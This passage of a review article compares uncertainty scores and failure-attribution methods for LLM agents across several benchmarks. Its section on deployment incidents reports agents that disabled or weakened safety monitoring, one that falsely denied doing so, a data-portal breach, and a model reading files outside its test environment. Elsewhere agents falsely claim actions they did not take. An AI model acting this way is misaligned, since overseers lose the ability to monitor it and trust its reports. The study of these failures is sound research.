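In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) replaced GPT-5.1's stated confidences with random numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplied those instead. Matsnev also tested a score equal to 1 divided by the number of steps. The table shows the AUROC averaged over three ways of prompting the agent for its confidence. WebShop is a simulated shopping site, and REAL consists of tasks on copies of 11 real websites.

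| Benchmark | Real confidences | Random numbers | 1 / number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| WebShop | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| REAL | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

On ALFWorld, random numbers matched the real confidences' AUROC of 0.92, which would normally be excellent, and the step count did better. On WebShop, real confidences added a few points. On REAL, length did not predict the outcome, and the confidences barely did. The paper's formula takes a root that would remove most of the effect of length. Random numbers could hardly have reached 0.93 with that root, so these results almost certainly come from plain products.

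Run length also predicts success to some extent on τ²-bench. Bouchard and Chauhan scored each run by its number of turns, treating shorter runs as more likely to succeed. Over the 15 combinations of model and task type, the AUROC of this score averages about 0.66, compared with about 0.59 for the probability that the model gave to "True" and 0.68 for judged agreement, which takes three more runs. For GPT-4o mini on telecom tasks, however, the turn count's AUROC was only 0.40, because the successful runs were slightly longer. Nobody combined length with the other scores, so it is unknown how much they would add to length alone.

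A run's total turn count is known only after the run ends, so it can't serve as a warning. During a run, the fair comparison is with a forecast based only on the number of steps taken so far. Lin and colleagues built such a forecast from past runs and compared it with the agent's own confidence on ALFWorld, counting each step of each run as one case.

| Forecast | AUROC, Qwen3.5-9B | AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B |
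|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated chance of success | 0.533 | 0.293 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.732 | 0.662 |
| Step number only | 0.755 | 0.768 |

Llama's forecasts were worse than guessing, so a monitor that relied on them would have done harm. Lin and colleagues recalibrated the forecasts against known outcomes, which cut the calibration error almost to zero, but only because the corrected forecast was nearly the same number every time. Recalibrating on labelled runs can correct the level of a score, but it can't make the score useful for distinguishing good runs from bad ones.

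The step number did well partly because the test counts each step as a case, and failed runs last longer, so they contribute more steps. Llama completed 32% of its runs, but only 11% of the steps in the test came from successful ones. Every run that reaches step 20 has the same step number at that point, so the number can't be used to predict which of those runs will fail. Comparing runs at the same step would show whether an agent's confidence adds information beyond the step number.

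The result reversed on HotpotQA. With Gemini, most runs were about equally short, so the step number ranked them no better than guessing. Stated confidence ranked them better, although its probabilities were much less accurate. With Qwen2.5-32B, the difference between the two forecasts was too small to tell which was better.

### Tools that raise or lower overconfidence

The kind of tool an agent uses also affects its confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared models that answered directly with models that could use a tool. Web search made the models more overconfident, whether they were only prompted to search or trained to do so by reinforcement learning. Running code made them less overconfident, and overconfidence was lowest in those trained to run code by reinforcement learning.

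Their explanation is that search results are noisy and ambiguous but still look like evidence, while code gives a definite result or an error message. Using the code tool would then be closer to doing mathematics, since the agent gets a check on its reasoning and not just more text to interpret. The distinction is probably less clear in practice, because code can run without an error and still do the wrong thing, as it did in the data-analysis tasks that Qiu and colleagues studied. In the refund example, running code could confirm that $40 plus $25 is $65, but not that the customer is entitled to both.

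An agent with many tools will use both search and calculation tools in one run. A single correction for overconfidence would then be too weak after a search or too strong after a calculation.

### Learning a forecast from whole runs

*Holistic Trajectory Calibration*, the method in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), combines many features of a finished run instead of relying on a single signal. These features range from broad trends in confidence to how stable confidence is within a step. A simple model, whose weights people can inspect, converts them into one probability of success.

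The researchers tested the method on eight benchmarks, with several language models and agent systems. The learned patterns transferred well between tasks, but transfer was limited when the new data differed too much from the training data. The researchers also trained a general version on several tasks and applied it to GAIA without further training. It had the lowest calibration error of the methods they compared, which is encouraging for transfer among agents. Lin and colleagues did not test the method, so it is unknown whether its late forecasts are also too high or how much it improves on the step number.

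*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examines a related risk, that a predictor trained on one agent may be miscalibrated when applied to another. This can happen simply because the agents have different success rates. Suppose a calibrated predictor learned from an agent that completes 70% of its tasks, and a company then applies it to one that completes 40%. Even if successful runs look alike for both agents, and so do failed ones, the odds behind every forecast have to be multiplied by

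(0.4 / 0.6) ÷ (0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.29.

A forecast of 70% has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. The correction lowers the odds to 0.67, which is a 40% chance of success. It lowers a forecast of 90% to 72%. The ranking of runs stays the same, but without the correction, a rule such as "ask a person below 0.8" would miss many runs that needed help. The correction requires an estimate of the new agent's success rate, and it would not be enough if the new agent also failed in different ways.

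### RUPA: following the links between steps

*From Sequence to Structure*, by Ma and colleagues, keeps the idea of passing uncertainty from step to step but changes the path it takes. Their method, RUPA, links the current step to any of several recent steps that seem relevant, such as an earlier attempt at the same call or a tool error that the agent is responding to. Each link has the weight

w = ρ · r · 0.8^(age − 1),

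where r is the strength of that kind of link, ρ is a factor learned from the data, and age is the number of steps back. Repetition has a strength of 0.95, feedback from a tool 0.85, and merely being the previous step 0.35. The current step inherits a weighted average of the uncertainty in the linked steps. The method then mixes in a fading average of all past uncertainty and adds the step's own.

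Suppose the previous step had an uncertainty of 0.1, and a tool error three steps back had 0.8. If ρ is the same for both, the weights are 0.35 and 0.85 × 0.64 = 0.54, and the inherited average is about 0.53. A method that looked only at the previous step would pass on 0.1. (RUPA also has a term for drifting away from the task, which this example leaves out.)

The researchers tested RUPA with six open models on τ²-bench, GAIA and Terminal-Bench 2, a set of software tasks done in a command line. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three benchmarks.

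| Model | Entropy | SAUP | UProp | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.559 | 0.595 | 0.588 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.579 | 0.608 | 0.595 | 0.645 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.711 | 0.761 | 0.721 | 0.780 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.806 | 0.842 | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.492 | 0.520 | 0.567 | 0.577 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.666 | 0.670 | 0.669 | 0.718 |

SAUP and UProp both beat entropy for all six models, by up to 7.5 points, and SAUP beat UProp for five of them. SAUP did better here than the controls in the earlier comparison would suggest. RUPA had the highest average for every model, one to five points above the best alternative, and came first in 14 of the 18 individual combinations. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. Plain entropy worked better for Gemma 4 31B than RUPA did for any model outside the Gemma family.

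The links themselves seem to matter. With MiniMax-M2.7, replacing them with random ones lowered the average AUROC from 0.718 to 0.681, about as much as removing them. RUPA also separated successes from failures among runs with similar entropy. But repetition is one of RUPA's strongest signals, and agents that repeat themselves have longer runs. Length may therefore account for some of the improvement, and the comparison includes no score based on length that would test this.

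RUPA can pass on only the uncertainty it detects. It estimates uncertainty in the agent's own steps from entropy, and uncertainty in tool results from signs such as errors, empty responses and contradictions. If an agent refunding a lamp confidently misreads its price in a normal order record, RUPA has almost no uncertainty to pass on to the refund step.

### Warnings that arrive in time

All the scores that Bouchard and Chauhan tested use the finished run. Even if accurate, they could help a shop review refunds but would come too late to stop one. Lin and colleagues found that in ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first error came about 35% of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama. At that step, the agents' average confidence in their action was about 85%.

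In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got at least as close to the goal as it had been before the error. Yet only 10% of Qwen's runs with an error and 8% of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues conclude that recovery uses up the steps the agent needs to finish. Even a well-founded warning is of little use to an agent that has used 45 of its 50 steps. Some of these tasks were probably harder to begin with, so the error may not have caused every failure.

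Lin and colleagues argue that a monitor should therefore estimate how much an intervention would help. In its simplest form, this is

A = Pr(success | hₜ, intervene) − Pr(success | hₜ, continue),

where hₜ is the history so far. Suppose an agent is about to refund $65, and its chance of completing the task correctly is 20%. If having a person check the call would raise that to 95%, the intervention is worth 75 percentage points. Once the money has left the account, the monitor may be almost certain of failure, with a 2% chance of success. But if a person could now raise it only to 10%, the intervention is worth 8 points. The later estimate is more confident but far less useful.

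The effect of an intervention is hard to measure because each run happens either with it or without it, and trying both from the same point requires a simulator.

The evidence on early warning is mixed. The *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit* cites a report that uncertainty became useful for prediction only near the end of a run. Ma and colleagues tested RUPA on the opening parts of runs, and its lead over other methods was largest when it was given only a small or moderate part. A live monitor could use the fixed step counts from some of those tests, but not the fixed percentages from others, because it wouldn't know when the run would end.

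The agent also used the score to choose its actions. At each step it drafted several actions and carried out the one with the lowest estimated uncertainty. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen3.5-27B completed 21.3% of tasks this way, compared with 10.5% when choosing at random and 15.0% with SAUP, the best of the other scores. On GAIA the gain over random choice was smaller, from 26.1% to 29.7%. These results are stronger evidence of practical value than an AUROC because the score was available early enough to affect the outcome. The test does not cover runs in which every draft is wrong and the agent should stop.

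Another early intervention is to ask the user a question. Matsnev had agents give separate scores for how sure they were of their next action and for whether the request left out something important. Agents had to ask for clarification if the second score reached 0.5. He removed details from half of the ALFWorld and WebShop tasks and measured whether agents asked in the right cases. On ALFWorld, the average F1 was 73% higher with separate scores than with a single general confidence score.

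That improvement was over a low baseline. An agent that asked about every task would have an F1 of 0.67, because half the tasks need a question and it would miss none of them. Matsnev's method averaged 0.68 on ALFWorld and 0.46 on WebShop. It did decide correctly whether to ask in about 68% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 50% for always asking, but on WebShop it did no better than chance.

Asking agents to report their uncertainty may also make them slightly worse at the task. Over five benchmarks and five models, the average success rate was 28.6% when agents stated their confidence but did not see it again, 27.8% when they kept a record of past confidence, and 27.0% with the separate score for unclear requests. Matsnev found failed runs in which the agent spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was clear and little on the action itself.

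## What records of agent failures show about the gap from mathematics

Scoring steps can help only if failures show up in the steps. They do in the algebra problem, because a wrong answer requires a wrong line. Agents may differ in six ways. They can take irreversible actions, receive wrong or stale data, pursue an unclear goal, have several valid next steps, reach the goal by a route the rules forbid, or do harm outside the task. Records of agents' runs contain cases or counts for all of these except wrong or stale data.

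### How agents fail with real tools

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks that use 220 tools on 36 live servers. The requests never name a tool. A typical task offers 15 tools and requires about four. A run passes if a judge model finds that the final answer covers at least 75% of a list of facts. The best model, Muse Spark, passed 82.2% of the tasks, and the weakest passed 40.2%. Toolathlon, the benchmark introduced in *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), spans 32 applications and 604 tools. When the benchmark was released, the best model completed 38.6% of the tasks.

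An automated diagnosis assigned one main cause to each of about 6,900 failures on MCP-Atlas.

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Stopped too early | 18.7% |
| Misunderstood the task | 15.1% |
| Combined the evidence wrongly | 12.0% |
| Never called a tool | 10.5% |
| Did not recover from a tool error | 10.3% |
| Chose the wrong tool | 9.0% |
| Misread a tool's response | 7.6% |
| Made a badly formed call | 6.9% |
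| Invented a fact | 4.1% |
| Made a logical error | 4.1% |
| Broke a constraint | 1.7% |

Logical errors, the most similar to subtracting 12 instead of adding it, account for only one failure in 25. In nearly 30% of the failures, the agent left something out, either by stopping too early or by never calling a tool. Every earlier call might deserve a good score. A scorer could still mark the final message as premature, but it would have to work out which evidence was missing.

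Skill at mathematics did not guarantee skill with tools. The model o3 Pro does very well on mathematics benchmarks, but it passed only 44.5% of the tasks. In 40% of its failures, it never called a tool.

Transfer looks more promising for two of the newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They stopped too early in fewer than 4% of their failures. Wrongly combined evidence and logical errors together made up 31% and 34% of their failures respectively, compared with 16% for all models. These mistakes resemble the ones that scorers learn to find in written reasoning. However, GLM-5.1, from a third company, has almost the same failure profile, and none of the other 17 models has a similar one. Three companies may have improved their models in the same way, but a change in the automated diagnosis would produce the same pattern.

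None of the eleven causes covers a tool that returns wrong or outdated data without an error message. If the policy tool in the refund example returned last year's rules, the failure would have to be attributed to the agent. Stale data may well be an important difference from mathematics, but these records can't show how often it causes a failure.

### More than one right way

There is better evidence that agents can have several valid next steps. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed about 7,000 Toolathlon runs, in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. Lee measured the similarity of two runs by dividing the number of tools used in both by the number used in at least one of them. For example, if one run used the order, policy and refund tools and another used only the order and refund tools, their similarity would be 2/3.

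In 58% of the tasks, the sets of tools used in successful runs by different models had an average overlap above 0.6. In the other tasks, successful agents used quite different sets of tools. The overlap measure ignores the order and arguments of the calls, so the real variety is greater. A scorer that compares each step with a single reference solution would therefore often reject valid steps.

Valid results also vary in form, which is a problem for methods that get step labels from outcomes. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts reviewed 1,302 runs by web agents from four models on five benchmarks. The benchmarks' rule-based checks recognised only 55.9% of the runs that the experts judged successful. One task was to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The check required the exact text "Acadia National Park", so it would reject a full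 sentence with the same answer.

On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, GPT-4o's success rate was 25.6% according to the checks and 42.3% according to the experts. Rollout labels or implicit rewards based on such a check would count many good steps as bad. An algebra answer can also be written in several forms, but a program can usually recognise that "x = 9" and "9" are the same.

### Harm that a success score leaves out

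The experts also recorded whether each agent took unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, such as buying several irrelevant products when the user wanted one. The published results imply that about 72 of the 1,106 runs in the test set (6.5%) had this problem.

Lù and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to identify runs with side effects. Experts found side effects in only 6.5% to 7.2% of the runs it flagged, depending on what it was shown of the web page. Flagging runs at random would have done about as well. A trained step scorer might do better, since GPT-4o mini is a small, older model and was judging whole runs, but the task is clearly different from finding an arithmetic mistake.

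Judging success was easier but still unreliable. Of the runs that the 12 judges called successful, at least 30% had failed. In one case, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent only put it in the basket, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In another, the agent wrote that it had applied a search filter when it had not, and the judge repeated the claim. A scorer in mathematics has only the written solution to judge, but an agent's account can differ from what it did, so a scorer has to compare the account with the observations.

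A run can also succeed by breaking a rule. Fan and colleagues found that tool-heavy runs in AgentProcessBench tended to fail late through policy violations. On MCP-Atlas, constraint violations caused only 1.7% of the failures, but that figure would exclude any run that broke a rule and still gave the right answer, because the benchmark scores only the final answer and the diagnosis covered only failed runs. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test set for agents that operate a computer, avoids both problems. Its annotators check for harmful side effects when they judge success, and they label bad actions within successful runs.

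#### Incidents from deployment

Reports from AI companies show that such harm also occurs outside benchmarks. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Later that month, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

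These two cases are the clearest evidence here that unclear goals matter, because the agents and the company understood the same instructions differently. If the agents otherwise finished their work, a task-success score would not show the problem. A judge that relies on an agent's own account would have accepted the denial.

Another incident shows that some actions cannot be undone by any later step. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government heard about the breach only in September, though the prime minister called its direct effects minor.

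Anthropic reported cases involving disabled checks with its model Mythos 5.1. They occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, or fewer than 100 per million, and the model's aim was to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated low-severity.

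Incident reports are highly selective. Each company decides what counts as an incident and which incidents to publish, and it can report only what its monitoring or someone outside has noticed. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs its 19 cases came from, and Anthropic's rate covers only monitored completions, so the two companies' figures can't be compared. The reports show that these kinds of harm occur, but not how common they are or how many incidents a step scorer would have prevented.

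### Finding the step that caused a failure

To train or repair agents, developers need to know which step made a run fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Who&When dataset to test whether models can find that step. The dataset contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems working on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web tasks. Each annotation marks the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

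The decisive error in an agent's run differs from the first error in a derivation. An agent may make a harmless mistake at step 2 and a fatal one at step 7, and only the mistake at step 7 is decisive. Deciding which mistakes were harmless requires judging what would have happened without them. Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled those by discussion.

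With GPT-4o, the best way to find the decisive step was to show the model the record one step at a time until it reported a mistake. This method found the step in 14.2% of cases, averaged over the two parts of the dataset and over tests with and without the correct answer to the question. Guessing would have scored 11.6% on the same average. Showing the model the whole record identified the responsible agent more often, in 53.5% of cases, but was worse than guessing at finding the step. On the longest records, with 93 to 130 steps, every method scored close to zero.

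Newer models do much better, but still not well. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on both parts of Who&When. The short records average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Decisive step found, short records | Decisive step found, long records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
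| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |

The percentages are consistent with only 63 short and 28 long records, so the gap between the best and worst models on long records is four cases.

On ProcessBench, the older o1-mini reached an F1 of 87.9 on solutions about as long as the short records. The two benchmarks use different measures, and Who&When includes doubtful cases of the kind that ProcessBench leaves out. Less certain labels therefore probably explain some of the gap, but a difference this large is hard to explain by labels alone.

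Methods designed to search for the faulty step have not closed the gap. *FALAT* (2026), which traces how steps depend on one another, found the exact step in 46.0% of runs by automatically generated systems and 29.1% of runs by hand-built ones. Allowing an error of five steps in either direction raised the best result on the hand-built systems to 53.4%. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) first narrows the record to a few candidate steps, and its best combination of methods reached 50.0%. An answer within five steps may help a developer debug an agent, but it isn't precise enough for blocking an action such as a refund.

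#### What models represent but do not report

Zheng and colleagues also found that the internal states of small models contain more information about the decisive step than their answers do. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numerical state, on labelled failures. When prompted, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters found the step in at most 14.3% of the short records. A probe of the same model found it in 47.6%, nearly as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. On the long records, the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%.

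This favours training scorers on agent data, because even a small model may already represent much of what the scorer needs. But a probe trained on labelled runs can also learn where in a run the decisive error usually falls, which may make it look better than it is when compared with prompting. Wang and colleagues found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models' ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, so scorers that read only the written record may have less information to use in future.

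#### Many errors in one run

Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, labelled every error they found instead of only the decisive one. Their 148 runs on GAIA and SWE-bench contain 841 errors, or nearly six per run. Formatting mistakes and ignored instructions account for 42% of the errors, and many of these had little effect. The team encouraged some of them by adding instructions, such as output limits, to the software tasks. Failures of the surrounding system, such as a service refusing further requests, were rare, but the team considers them important because agents often can't recover from them.

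The records averaged about 290,000 tokens for GAIA and more than 600,000 for the software tasks, and three of the eight models could not process the software records. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on GAIA and 5.0% on the software tasks when it had to give both the type and the location of an error. The models date from spring 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The length of the records is a lasting difference from mathematics, where a scorer can usually read the whole solution at once.

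### Does the risk of failure grow steadily with length?

Long tasks fail more often, and two papers from 2025 describe the decline differently. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute that the task would take a person. If h is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, its success rate on a task of length t is

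S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks. It completes 80% of 19-minute tasks, but reaches 99% only on tasks that take less than a minute. These rates come from applying the product rule for step confidences to minutes instead of steps, with the same factor for every minute.

Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that the risk of error does not stay constant, because models made more errors when their context contained their own earlier errors. The models had to keep a running total and were given the plan and all the necessary facts, so the increase could not come from poor planning or missing knowledge. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected.

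Data from 2026 give some support to both. The household runs of Lin and colleagues fit a constant risk of a *first* error at each step, at least for one model. After 20 steps, 62% of that model's runs had no errors. At a constant risk, about 30% would have none after 50 steps, and 27% did.

The Toolathlon runs show what may happen afterwards. For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used. After an agent called a tool that was not on the list, the chance that its next call was also off the list rose by 22.7 percentage points, to more than double the usual rate. Among runs by the same model on the same task, successful runs stayed closer to the list than failed ones, but the difference became statistically detectable only about three-quarters of the way through.

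These results fit the idea that mistakes lead to further mistakes, but a call that isn't on the list isn't necessarily an error. An agent that takes a valid detour needing three unusual tools would produce the same pattern. The gap may also appear late partly because of how it is measured. Early in a run, every agent has used only a few tools, so successful and failed runs have little room to differ.

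Lee estimates that if the third of runs furthest from the list were restarted three-quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise by 8.8 points. By then, however, the agent may already have issued a refund.

Neither account gives much information about an individual task. Of the 2,286 combinations of model and task with three attempts, 65.0% failed every time, 12.5% succeeded every time and 22.5% had mixed results. The overall success rate was about 24%. If every combination had that chance of success, about 54% would have had mixed results and only 1% would have succeeded every time. Most of the variation therefore comes from which model attempts which task. A scorer that only recognised the combinations that always fail would have a high AUROC on these runs, even if it identified no mistakes in them.

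### What agents share with mathematics

The records also support the case for transfer, because they show that agents can notice and repair errors, much as a model can correct a line of algebra. In the data Fan and colleagues collected, 4% to 14% of the steps in successful runs were wrong, depending on the benchmark. On τ²-bench, that is about one wrong step per successful run. Some of these steps were probably harmless, but the agents must have repaired others. As the household runs showed, repair is less dependable on long tasks, where the agent may run out of steps.

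A system can also run and test an agent's code, and use rules to check whether its tool calls are well formed. Neither check depends on the agent's account of what it did. On MCP-Atlas, these rules should catch most of the badly formed calls, which caused 6.9% of the failures.

Rule-based checks of outcomes have a similar advantage. In AgentRewardBench, a pass from the official checks was better evidence of success than a pass from any judge model. Experts judged 83.8% of the runs that the checks passed to be successful, compared with at most 69.8% of the runs that any judge model passed. The checks also missed many successes, so a developer could use their passes as fairly clean training labels, provided the failures do not count as proof of bad work.

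Rules cover the most common failures much less well. Stopping too early, misunderstanding the task and combining evidence wrongly caused 46% of the failures on MCP-Atlas, and a program can rarely detect these errors without knowing the right answer. Learned scorers would have to find them, but the results on Who&When suggest that these scorers will often choose the wrong step.

Imprecise scorers can still be useful over many runs. In the hand-built system in Who&When, all three methods identified the agent that most often made the decisive error, even though they rarely found the exact step. A shop could learn from a thousand failed runs that its agent usually goes wrong when it reads the refund policy, and rewrite the policy or add a check at that point.
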